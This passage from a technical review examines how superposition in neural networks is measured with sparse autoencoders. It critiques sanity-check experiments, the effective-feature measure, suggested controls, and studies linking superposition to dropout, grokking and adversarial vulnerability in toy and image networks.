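*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted the SAE's training. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained the encoder. Another froze the encoder directions at their random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE. A third let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

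They trained these SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions in the layers they studied, with K = 73,728, or 32 latents per dimension. These are averages over three seeds for one type of SAE on layer 12, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
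| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test selects the latent that best predicts a property, such as the language of a text, and measures its accuracy. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

The experiment is also a direct control for the count of live latents. Korznikov and colleagues report that 0.1% of latents were dead in fully trained SAEs, 0.5% with fixed decoder directions and 1% with fixed encoder directions. That gives 32.0, 31.8 and 31.7 live latents per dimension. The count is nearly the same whether the SAE's directions are learned or random. The language model has features in all three cases, but the count doesn't depend on whether the SAE has found them.

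Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the restricted SAEs as matching the fully trained ones. The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 of their comparisons, and it was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three seeds, a difference that isn't significant may still be real. The main comparison also picks the best restricted SAE separately for each score. The one with the best editing score had a probing accuracy of 0.66, not the 0.69 quoted beside it.

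The third version also has more freedom than "close to random" suggests. A minimum cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, enough to overlap by 0.6 with any chosen perpendicular direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only 0.02, so this latent could have learned a great deal about a feature. Even with a minimum cosine of 0.95, the overlap could reach 0.31. SAEs under that stricter limit explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.68 on editing. The version with fixed decoder directions is a cleaner control, and it performed much worse than the trained SAE on everything except probing.

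The causal editing score has a high floor. In this test, researchers change latents to alter one fact and leave others intact, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. One of the restricted SAEs on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, so it had evidently failed. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE, so on that layer the test can hardly distinguish a working SAE from a broken one.

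Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. One type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. If that SAE used its latents about equally, ψ would be close to 32, the true number of features per dimension, even though the SAE had found almost none of the features. Another type recovered 99.9% of the features, so it was possible to recover them from this data.

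### Does a recovered direction affect the output?

Even an SAE with the right directions may have latents that don't affect the network's output. Bal tested this in a toy model that represents 22 features in eight dimensions, using SAEs with 128 latents. Bal matched each feature to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign, then activated the feature alone and set the matched latent to zero. If the latent carries the feature, the network's output for that feature should fall while the other outputs barely change.

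The audit claims that up to 77% of recovered features in a poor SAE had a matched latent with no effect. This figure is based on 17 of 22 matched latents, which never fired when their feature was present. The abstract describes all 17 as passing a similarity threshold of 0.90, but the text names only one that did. In SAEs with these settings, only about 11% of the 22 features passed the threshold on average, so 17 could not have passed it.

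A later run, with one seed for each SAE, gave more modest figures. The matched latent never fired for 3 of the 18 features that passed the threshold in the poor SAE, and for 2 of the 22 in a good one. The number of recovered features in the poor SAE had risen from about two to 18, far outside the variation Bal had seen across three earlier seeds. Bal attributes the change in the counts to training that ended with different weights.

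All five silent latents have the same explanation. The toy model stores some features as antipodal pairs, and a single decoder direction lies along the line that both features share. Because the audit ignores the sign, it matches the same latent to both. In one pair, the latent fired every time for feature 1 and never for feature 8, although its direction matched both almost perfectly. Since activations can't be negative, this latent can't represent feature 8. The SAE may have a second latent that does, and a search that kept the sign could find it.

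Forcing the latent to a negative value increased the output for feature 8 and had little effect on the outputs for other features. A direction can therefore be useful for changing a network's behaviour even if the latent does not indicate that the feature is present.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping. Only seven had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5, and one of the seven never fired. Removing a matched latent affected words related to its concept more than words for the other concepts, by a median factor of 1.6. The 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 5.3, so the effect may not be specific to the concept. The audit didn't test random directions or a random-weight network to show how large a ratio to expect by chance.

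Latents that fire without affecting the output are a bigger concern for a measure of superposition than silent latents, which add nothing to F. Finding the ones that fire without effect takes an intervention, which Shi and colleagues also require for the strongest claims about a feature.

### How to check a reported ψ

These results suggest four checks, all with the same SAE design, dictionary size, penalty and number of samples as the original measurement:

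1. **Matched noise.** Generate Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, train an SAE on it and calculate ψ. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the value of 4 for uniform noise with K = 4m may not apply. Covariance alone can also help an SAE considerably. When Korznikov and colleagues drew fixed decoder directions to match it, explained variance rose from 0.43 to 0.57. The researcher should therefore also compare how well the two SAEs reconstruct their data at the same L0.
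2. **Random weights.** Run the same text through a network with random weights. Redrawing each weight matrix with its trained mean and variance is better than using the model from before training, whose activations can have a very different scale. The SAE's penalty has a different effect at a different scale, which would change F. Running the test with and without the trained embeddings would help to show how much of ψ comes from them.
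3. **Several seeds.** Repeat the measurement and both controls with different seeds, for the SAE and, where possible, for the network. The difference between the trained network and a control should be clearly larger than the variation between seeds.
4. **Intervention.** Choose latents with probability proportional to their share of total activation, since F gives more weight to latents with larger shares. Remove each one's contribution and measure the change in the network's output. Then repeat with random directions, making changes of the same size.

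Suppose a trained layer has a ψ of 3.5, a random-weight version has 3.4 and matched noise has 3.8, with a spread of 0.2 between seeds. The 3.5 is then no evidence of learned superposition. Learned superposition is still possible, because the trained layer could have replaced thousands of token features with the same number of more abstract ones. If the random-weight version had a ψ of 1.2 instead, training would clearly have changed how the SAE uses its latents. But feature splitting could still explain the increase, and the intervention test would not exclude that explanation, because several latents for one feature can each affect the output.

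Published studies have covered parts of this procedure. Bereska and colleagues used three seeds when they measured how training against adversarial inputs changes F. Paulo and Belrose compared latents across nine seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues compared them across 96 and also measured how removing latents affected predictions. Heap and colleagues ran the random-weight control, using five seeds for their smallest model, and ran the noise comparison on synthetic data and word vectors. Korznikov and colleagues combined random directions, three seeds and an intervention test. Neither of the last two studies reported F or ψ, but calculating them would require only each latent's total activation, which their SAEs already produce.

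## What have the measures found in trained networks?

Bereska and colleagues have calculated F for a language model, small networks trained with dropout, a network learning modular addition, and image classifiers trained to resist attacks. They call all of these results preliminary except those for the image classifiers. They don't report the noise or random-weight controls from the previous section for any of these networks, so we need to ask whether a known error in the measure could have produced each result.

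### Two figures for one layer of Pythia-70M

Pythia-70M has six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Bereska and colleagues used existing SAEs, each with K = 32,768, for the outputs of the attention blocks, the outputs of the MLPs and the residual stream. They ran the SAEs on 20,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and summed each latent's activations over all tokens. F was highest for the MLPs, lower for the residual stream and lowest for attention. F rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones, rose again and fell at the end.

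The peak was at the MLP in layer 1, for which the paper gives two figures. A caption gives the F of about 10,000 mentioned earlier, or 20 per dimension, while the main text gives 5,600 out of 21,000 live latents, or 11 per dimension. Both are possible with that many live latents, since F would be about 10,000 if total activation fell with rank as 1/rank^0.67 and about 5,400 if it fell as 1/rank^0.8. The two figures might come from different samples of text, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is safest to quote a range of 11 to 20 per dimension.

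Bereska and colleagues also report that F stops growing after 20,000 samples. But they describe using only 20,000 samples, so this is weak evidence that F had settled.

A ψ of 11 would normally suggest a great deal of superposition, but the dictionary has 64 latents per dimension, so splitting could also produce that value. The splitting would have to be extreme, with each of 512 perpendicular features divided into 11 equally used latents.

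The comparison between parts of the network has a different problem. It is unclear why F is lower for the residual stream than for MLPs. MLPs add their output to the residual stream, so a feature that an MLP writes ends up there too, unless something else cancels it.

The residual stream may have a lower F than MLP outputs because a few strong features dominate it. Suppose an MLP writes 1,000 equally active features, and the residual stream already contains one feature with as much total activation as all 1,000 together. The stream then has 1,001 features, but its F is only 63, compared with 1,000 for the MLP's output. Alternatively, the SAE for the residual stream may miss weak features. In either case, the lower F would not mean that the residual stream represents fewer features.

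Bereska and colleagues compare the rise and fall across layers with earlier work on intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways activations vary around a given point. Intrinsic dimension also peaks in the early to middle layers, but it can't exceed m, so it can't confirm a count of 11 or 20 features per dimension. The SAEs for different layers may also split features to different degrees, which could itself create peaks.

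### Dropout, grokking and the scale of activations

The other results compare networks trained in different ways. Such comparisons can be misleading if training changes the scale of the activations, because the same penalty then has a different effect. In the earlier example of one strong feature and four weak ones, F was 2.0 with a penalty of 0.1. The layer still represents the same five features if all the activations double or halve, but F rises to 2.4 when they double and falls to 1 when they halve, because the four weak latents then stop firing.

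Researchers can avoid this by rescaling each network's activations to a common size before training the SAEs. Bereska and colleagues don't describe doing so, and they used the same penalty, 0.1, for most of their own SAEs.

**Dropout** sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step, so that the network can't depend too much on any one neuron. Marshall and Kirchner found earlier that it makes neurons more polysemantic, because networks store each feature in several neurons, so the feature survives when some are set to zero. Bereska and colleagues tested its effect on superposition with the sparse parity task described earlier, using 16 to 128 hidden neurons and dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. As the rate increased, F fell steadily, by up to 50%.

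These two findings are compatible because spreading a feature over three neurons changes its direction, but it is still one feature. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these redundant copies use up capacity, leaving room for fewer features. In support of this, F fell less in larger networks, which have more spare capacity.

However, accuracy also fell as dropout increased. A network that can no longer solve one of its three tasks needs fewer features for that reason alone, and a small network is likely to fail a task at a lower dropout rate than a large one. Comparing networks with equal accuracy would help separate the two explanations. Dropout may also change the scale of the activations, so they would need rescaling before the comparison.

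**Grokking** is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorised its training data. Bereska and colleagues used 40% of the possible pairs of numbers to train a network with 48 hidden neurons to calculate (a + b) mod 53, the remainder after dividing a + b by 53. F fell sharply when the network began to answer correctly on the other 60%. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network had been storing individual answers in many overlapping features and then replaced them with a compact rule.

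F also correlated with the local learning coefficient, which estimates a network's complexity from how its loss responds to small changes in the weights. The correlation over training was 0.908, but it comes from up to 100 checkpoints of a single run. Two quantities that both fall during a run can easily have a high correlation. For example, if one falls in a straight line over 100 checkpoints and the other stays constant for 60 and then drops once, their correlation is 0.85. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 is also hard to interpret, because neighbouring checkpoints are not independent observations.

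The sharp drop in F when the network generalised is more informative than the correlation. But training included weight decay, so the activations may have shrunk when the network's method changed. F could then have fallen without any loss of features. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and rescaled activations would take little compute for a network this small.

### Why superposition could make networks easy to attack

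An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network get it wrong. Elhage and colleagues proposed that superposition makes such attacks easier, and found that toy networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable.

Suppose that an attacker can change the toy model's input by a vector of length ε. If the feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the attacker can change the dot product for feature i by at most ε. If the directions overlap, small changes to the other features also affect it, and the maximum becomes

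ε × √(Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²).

For the pentagon, the sum is 2.5, so the attacker can change the dot product by 1.58ε. The squared change can be 2.5 times as large as without superposition, which matches the 2.5 features per dimension. The two numbers also match for any n directions of length 1 spread evenly over m dimensions, since the sum is then n/m. The bias and ReLU alter the result somewhat, but in a toy model we should expect vulnerability to follow features per dimension closely, because both depend on the same matrix.

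Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found such a relationship. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions at different levels of sparsity, and estimated features per dimension as ‖W‖²/m. (The printed formula divides by n, but their values above 1 would then make little sense.) With attacks like those of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

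Gorton and Lewis also used an attack that follows the gradient of the total reconstruction error. Vulnerability still rose with superposition overall, but it dipped when the features formed antipodal pairs. They suspect that some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others, even with the same number of features per dimension.

Another experiment tested the reverse direction by training toy networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

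Training length probably doesn't explain the difference. The robust networks apparently also trained for longer, and stopping too early can look like superposition, but Bal saw this in toy networks only at 95% sparsity and above. Gorton and Lewis went no higher than 90%.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy network that classifies its input. The input contains evidence for n classes, and the network has to pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into m dimensions. Here the classes are the features, so their number is known. Accuracy under attack fell steeply as the number of classes per dimension rose:

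| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't fully explain the decline in accuracy, although having more classes might make the task easier to attack even without superposition. The network with ten classes in five dimensions kept an accuracy of 87.2%, while the one with only eight classes in two dimensions fell to 11.1%. An independent replication in 2026 found the same decline, although its figures differed by up to 19 percentage points. At three classes per dimension, it found almost no difference between the two widths.

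The overlaps also predict how an attack will change the inputs. To make the network choose class t instead of class s, the most efficient attack changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and the difference between the directions of t and s. This changes only the inputs for s and t if all the directions are perpendicular, but also changes inputs for unrelated classes if the directions overlap. Attacks found by an ordinary search matched this prediction with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

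### Reconstruction error and L0 in image networks

Gorton and Lewis used SAEs on full image networks. Other researchers had trained versions of the convolutional network ResNet-18 on the ImageNet photo collection to resist attacks of different strengths. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each version's activations, then trained SAEs on them that could use 8, 16 or 32 latents per input. Reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks.

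They take this as evidence that robust networks have less superposition. They reason that superposition gives an SAE more features to represent and more interference to deal with, and they say they have no other hypothesis for why the error would fall.

Another possibility is that fewer features are active on each image. Suppose one layer has 32 perpendicular features active on every input and another has 64. An SAE with 32 active latents can reconstruct the first layer perfectly but must leave out half of the active features in the second. Neither layer has any superposition. Reconstruction error therefore depends partly on how many features are active at once.

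Gorton and Lewis also measured L0, using a different type of SAE that doesn't fix it in advance. People could easily mistake this for a second comparison between robust and ordinary networks, but it compares attacked images with clean ones:

| Part of ResNet-18 | L0, clean images | L0, one-step attack | L0, repeated-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
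| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

Attacked images activated more latents throughout the network, and the repeated-step attack nearly tripled L0 in the last stage. We would expect this if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. However, changing the image doesn't change the network's weights or feature directions, so the rise in L0 can't be a rise in superposition.

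The rise could also come from the SAE, which learned its latents from normal images and may need more latents to describe any unfamiliar activations. Adding random noise of the same size to the images would be a useful control. Stevinson and colleagues include one in exploratory plots for a different image network. They also found that most attacks still worked after they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, with the network classifying at most 11% of the attacked images correctly.

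### Adversarial training can raise or lower F

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this with networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They trained each SAE with K = 4m and calculated F for several strengths of adversarial training.

Adversarial training raised F in some networks and lowered it in others. With two classes, F rose, sometimes doubling. With ten classes, it usually fell, by up to 60% in some layers. With three classes, it often rose under moderate adversarial training and fell under stronger training. The direction of the change also depended on width, with F falling in networks with eight hidden neurons or filters and rising in the widest networks, even with ten classes.

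They summarised each network by a slope, the change in F per unit of attack strength, divided by F without adversarial training. With a slope of 1, F rises by 30% when the attack strength goes from 0 to 0.3, the strongest they used on MNIST. They then estimated how the slope depends on the task and the network:

| Comparison | Change in slope |
| --- | --- |
| One step up in number of classes (2, 3, 5, 10) | −0.745 ± 0.122 |
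| Fashion-MNIST instead of MNIST | −1.467 |
| One unit of log width, networks with one hidden layer | +0.220 ± 0.037 |
| One unit of log width, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | +31.0 ± 2.0 |

The first value means that, at an attack strength of 0.3, each step up in the number of classes lowers F by about 22% of its original value. The comparison between two and ten classes used three random seeds per network.

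For Fashion-MNIST, the paper gives an uncertainty of ±0.156, but the reported t-value of −2.4 implies a standard error of about 0.61. The p-value is 0.047, so the difference is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The slopes for ResNet-18 look very large because they use a different scale of attack. The widest version had a slope of nearly 80, which would make F about 25 times its original value at an attack strength of 0.3, but the largest rise in any layer was fourfold. The attacks on CIFAR-10 must therefore have been much weaker, probably about 0.03 to 0.04, so these slopes can't be compared with those for MNIST. The relationship with width is also based on only four widths.

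A single slope also doesn't show how much the layers of ResNet-18 differed. F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. Bereska and colleagues weight layers by parameter count, and the late layers have most of the parameters, so an average that treated all layers equally would show a smaller increase.

Bereska and colleagues explain the overall pattern by comparing the demands of the task with the network's capacity. If there is capacity to spare, the network adds features that help it resist attacks. If there isn't, the network has to drop some. This is plausible, but several other things could contribute:

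- Adversarial training may change the scale of the activations. Gorton and Lewis noticed differences between their robust and ordinary networks, which is why they rescaled them.
- A narrow network may fail to learn a hard task under strong attacks. F would then fall because the network has learned less, as could happen with dropout.
- The slopes combine measurements on clean and attacked images. Attacked images can activate extra latents, so part of a slope may reflect the images instead of the network.
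- F can't exceed 4m. A narrow layer that starts close to this limit has little room to rise, although this wouldn't make F fall.

The paper also lists patterns that its explanation doesn't cover. For example, fully connected networks sometimes had fewer effective features with two classes than with three, and the effects were less statistically clear in these networks than in convolutional ones (p ≈ 0.09, compared with p < 0.02).

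### Do the results conflict?

At first sight, the results for ResNet-18 seem to contradict each other. Gorton and Lewis conclude that adversarial training reduces superposition, while Bereska and colleagues find that it greatly increases F in the late layers. But F, L0 and reconstruction error measure different things. Consider four layers with 50 dimensions each. In each layer, all features are used equally, the same number are active on every input, and the SAE has one correct latent per feature:

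| Layer | Features | Active on each input (L0) | F | ψ | Active features lost if the SAE may use only five latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 5 | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 200 | 5 | 200 | 4 | 0 |

If training changes layer A into layer C, L0 doubles while F halves. L0 is the number of latents active on each input, while F depends on how activation is shared among latents over the whole dataset. So F can be high even if each input activates only a few latents, as long as different inputs activate different ones.

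If training changes layer B into layer D, F doubles but an SAE limited to five latents reconstructs the activations better. Gorton and Lewis's reasoning would imply that superposition has fallen. It has actually doubled, as Bereska and colleagues' reasoning implies, because the number of features per dimension has risen from 2 to 4. Adversarial training could have this effect on the late layers of ResNet-18 if it made the network use more features overall but fewer on each image.

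We don't know whether that happened. The two studies also used different images, attacks, penalties and dictionary sizes, and only Gorton and Lewis describe rescaling the activations. To find out, researchers would need to calculate F, L0 and reconstruction error for the same pairs of robust and ordinary networks, on clean images and with rescaled activations.

A rise in F under adversarial training is also compatible with the claim that superposition makes networks vulnerable. A network could store more features and still become more robust, for example by arranging them so that overlaps do less damage. Adversarial training made Gorton and Lewis's toy networks more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension.

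### Changing the overlaps in a trained network

Stevinson and colleagues avoided SAEs by changing superposition directly in one layer of a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model. They trained it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and forced it to compress its final representation into 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions before choosing a class. The rows of the last weight matrix give the class directions, so their overlaps can be calculated exactly:

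| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack | Correlation between predicted and actual effects on other classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The last column shows how well the overlaps predict an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps predicted these side effects very well with two dimensions but predicted little with ten.

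But the attacks worked about equally well in every case. Accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points, although the average overlap fell to a fifth of its original value. If every image classified correctly under attack was also classified correctly without it, the network with the most overlap kept about 20% of its correct answers and the one with the least kept about 15%. In the toy network, by contrast, reducing the overlap almost eliminated successful attacks.

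One likely reason is that the experiment changed only the last step of the network. Its earlier layers may have had as much interference as before, or weaknesses unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. They didn't try adversarial training, so their results don't show whether it would change the overlaps.

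They also saw similar side effects without forcing the network to compress anything. Its final representation had 384 dimensions, far more than it needed for ten classes. But as they increased weight decay, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation in the last column rose from 0.14 to 0.79. If only the ten classes count as features, the number of features per dimension in use rose from 0.3 to 1.7. Dividing by all 384 dimensions would give 0.03 throughout, which wouldn't show the change.
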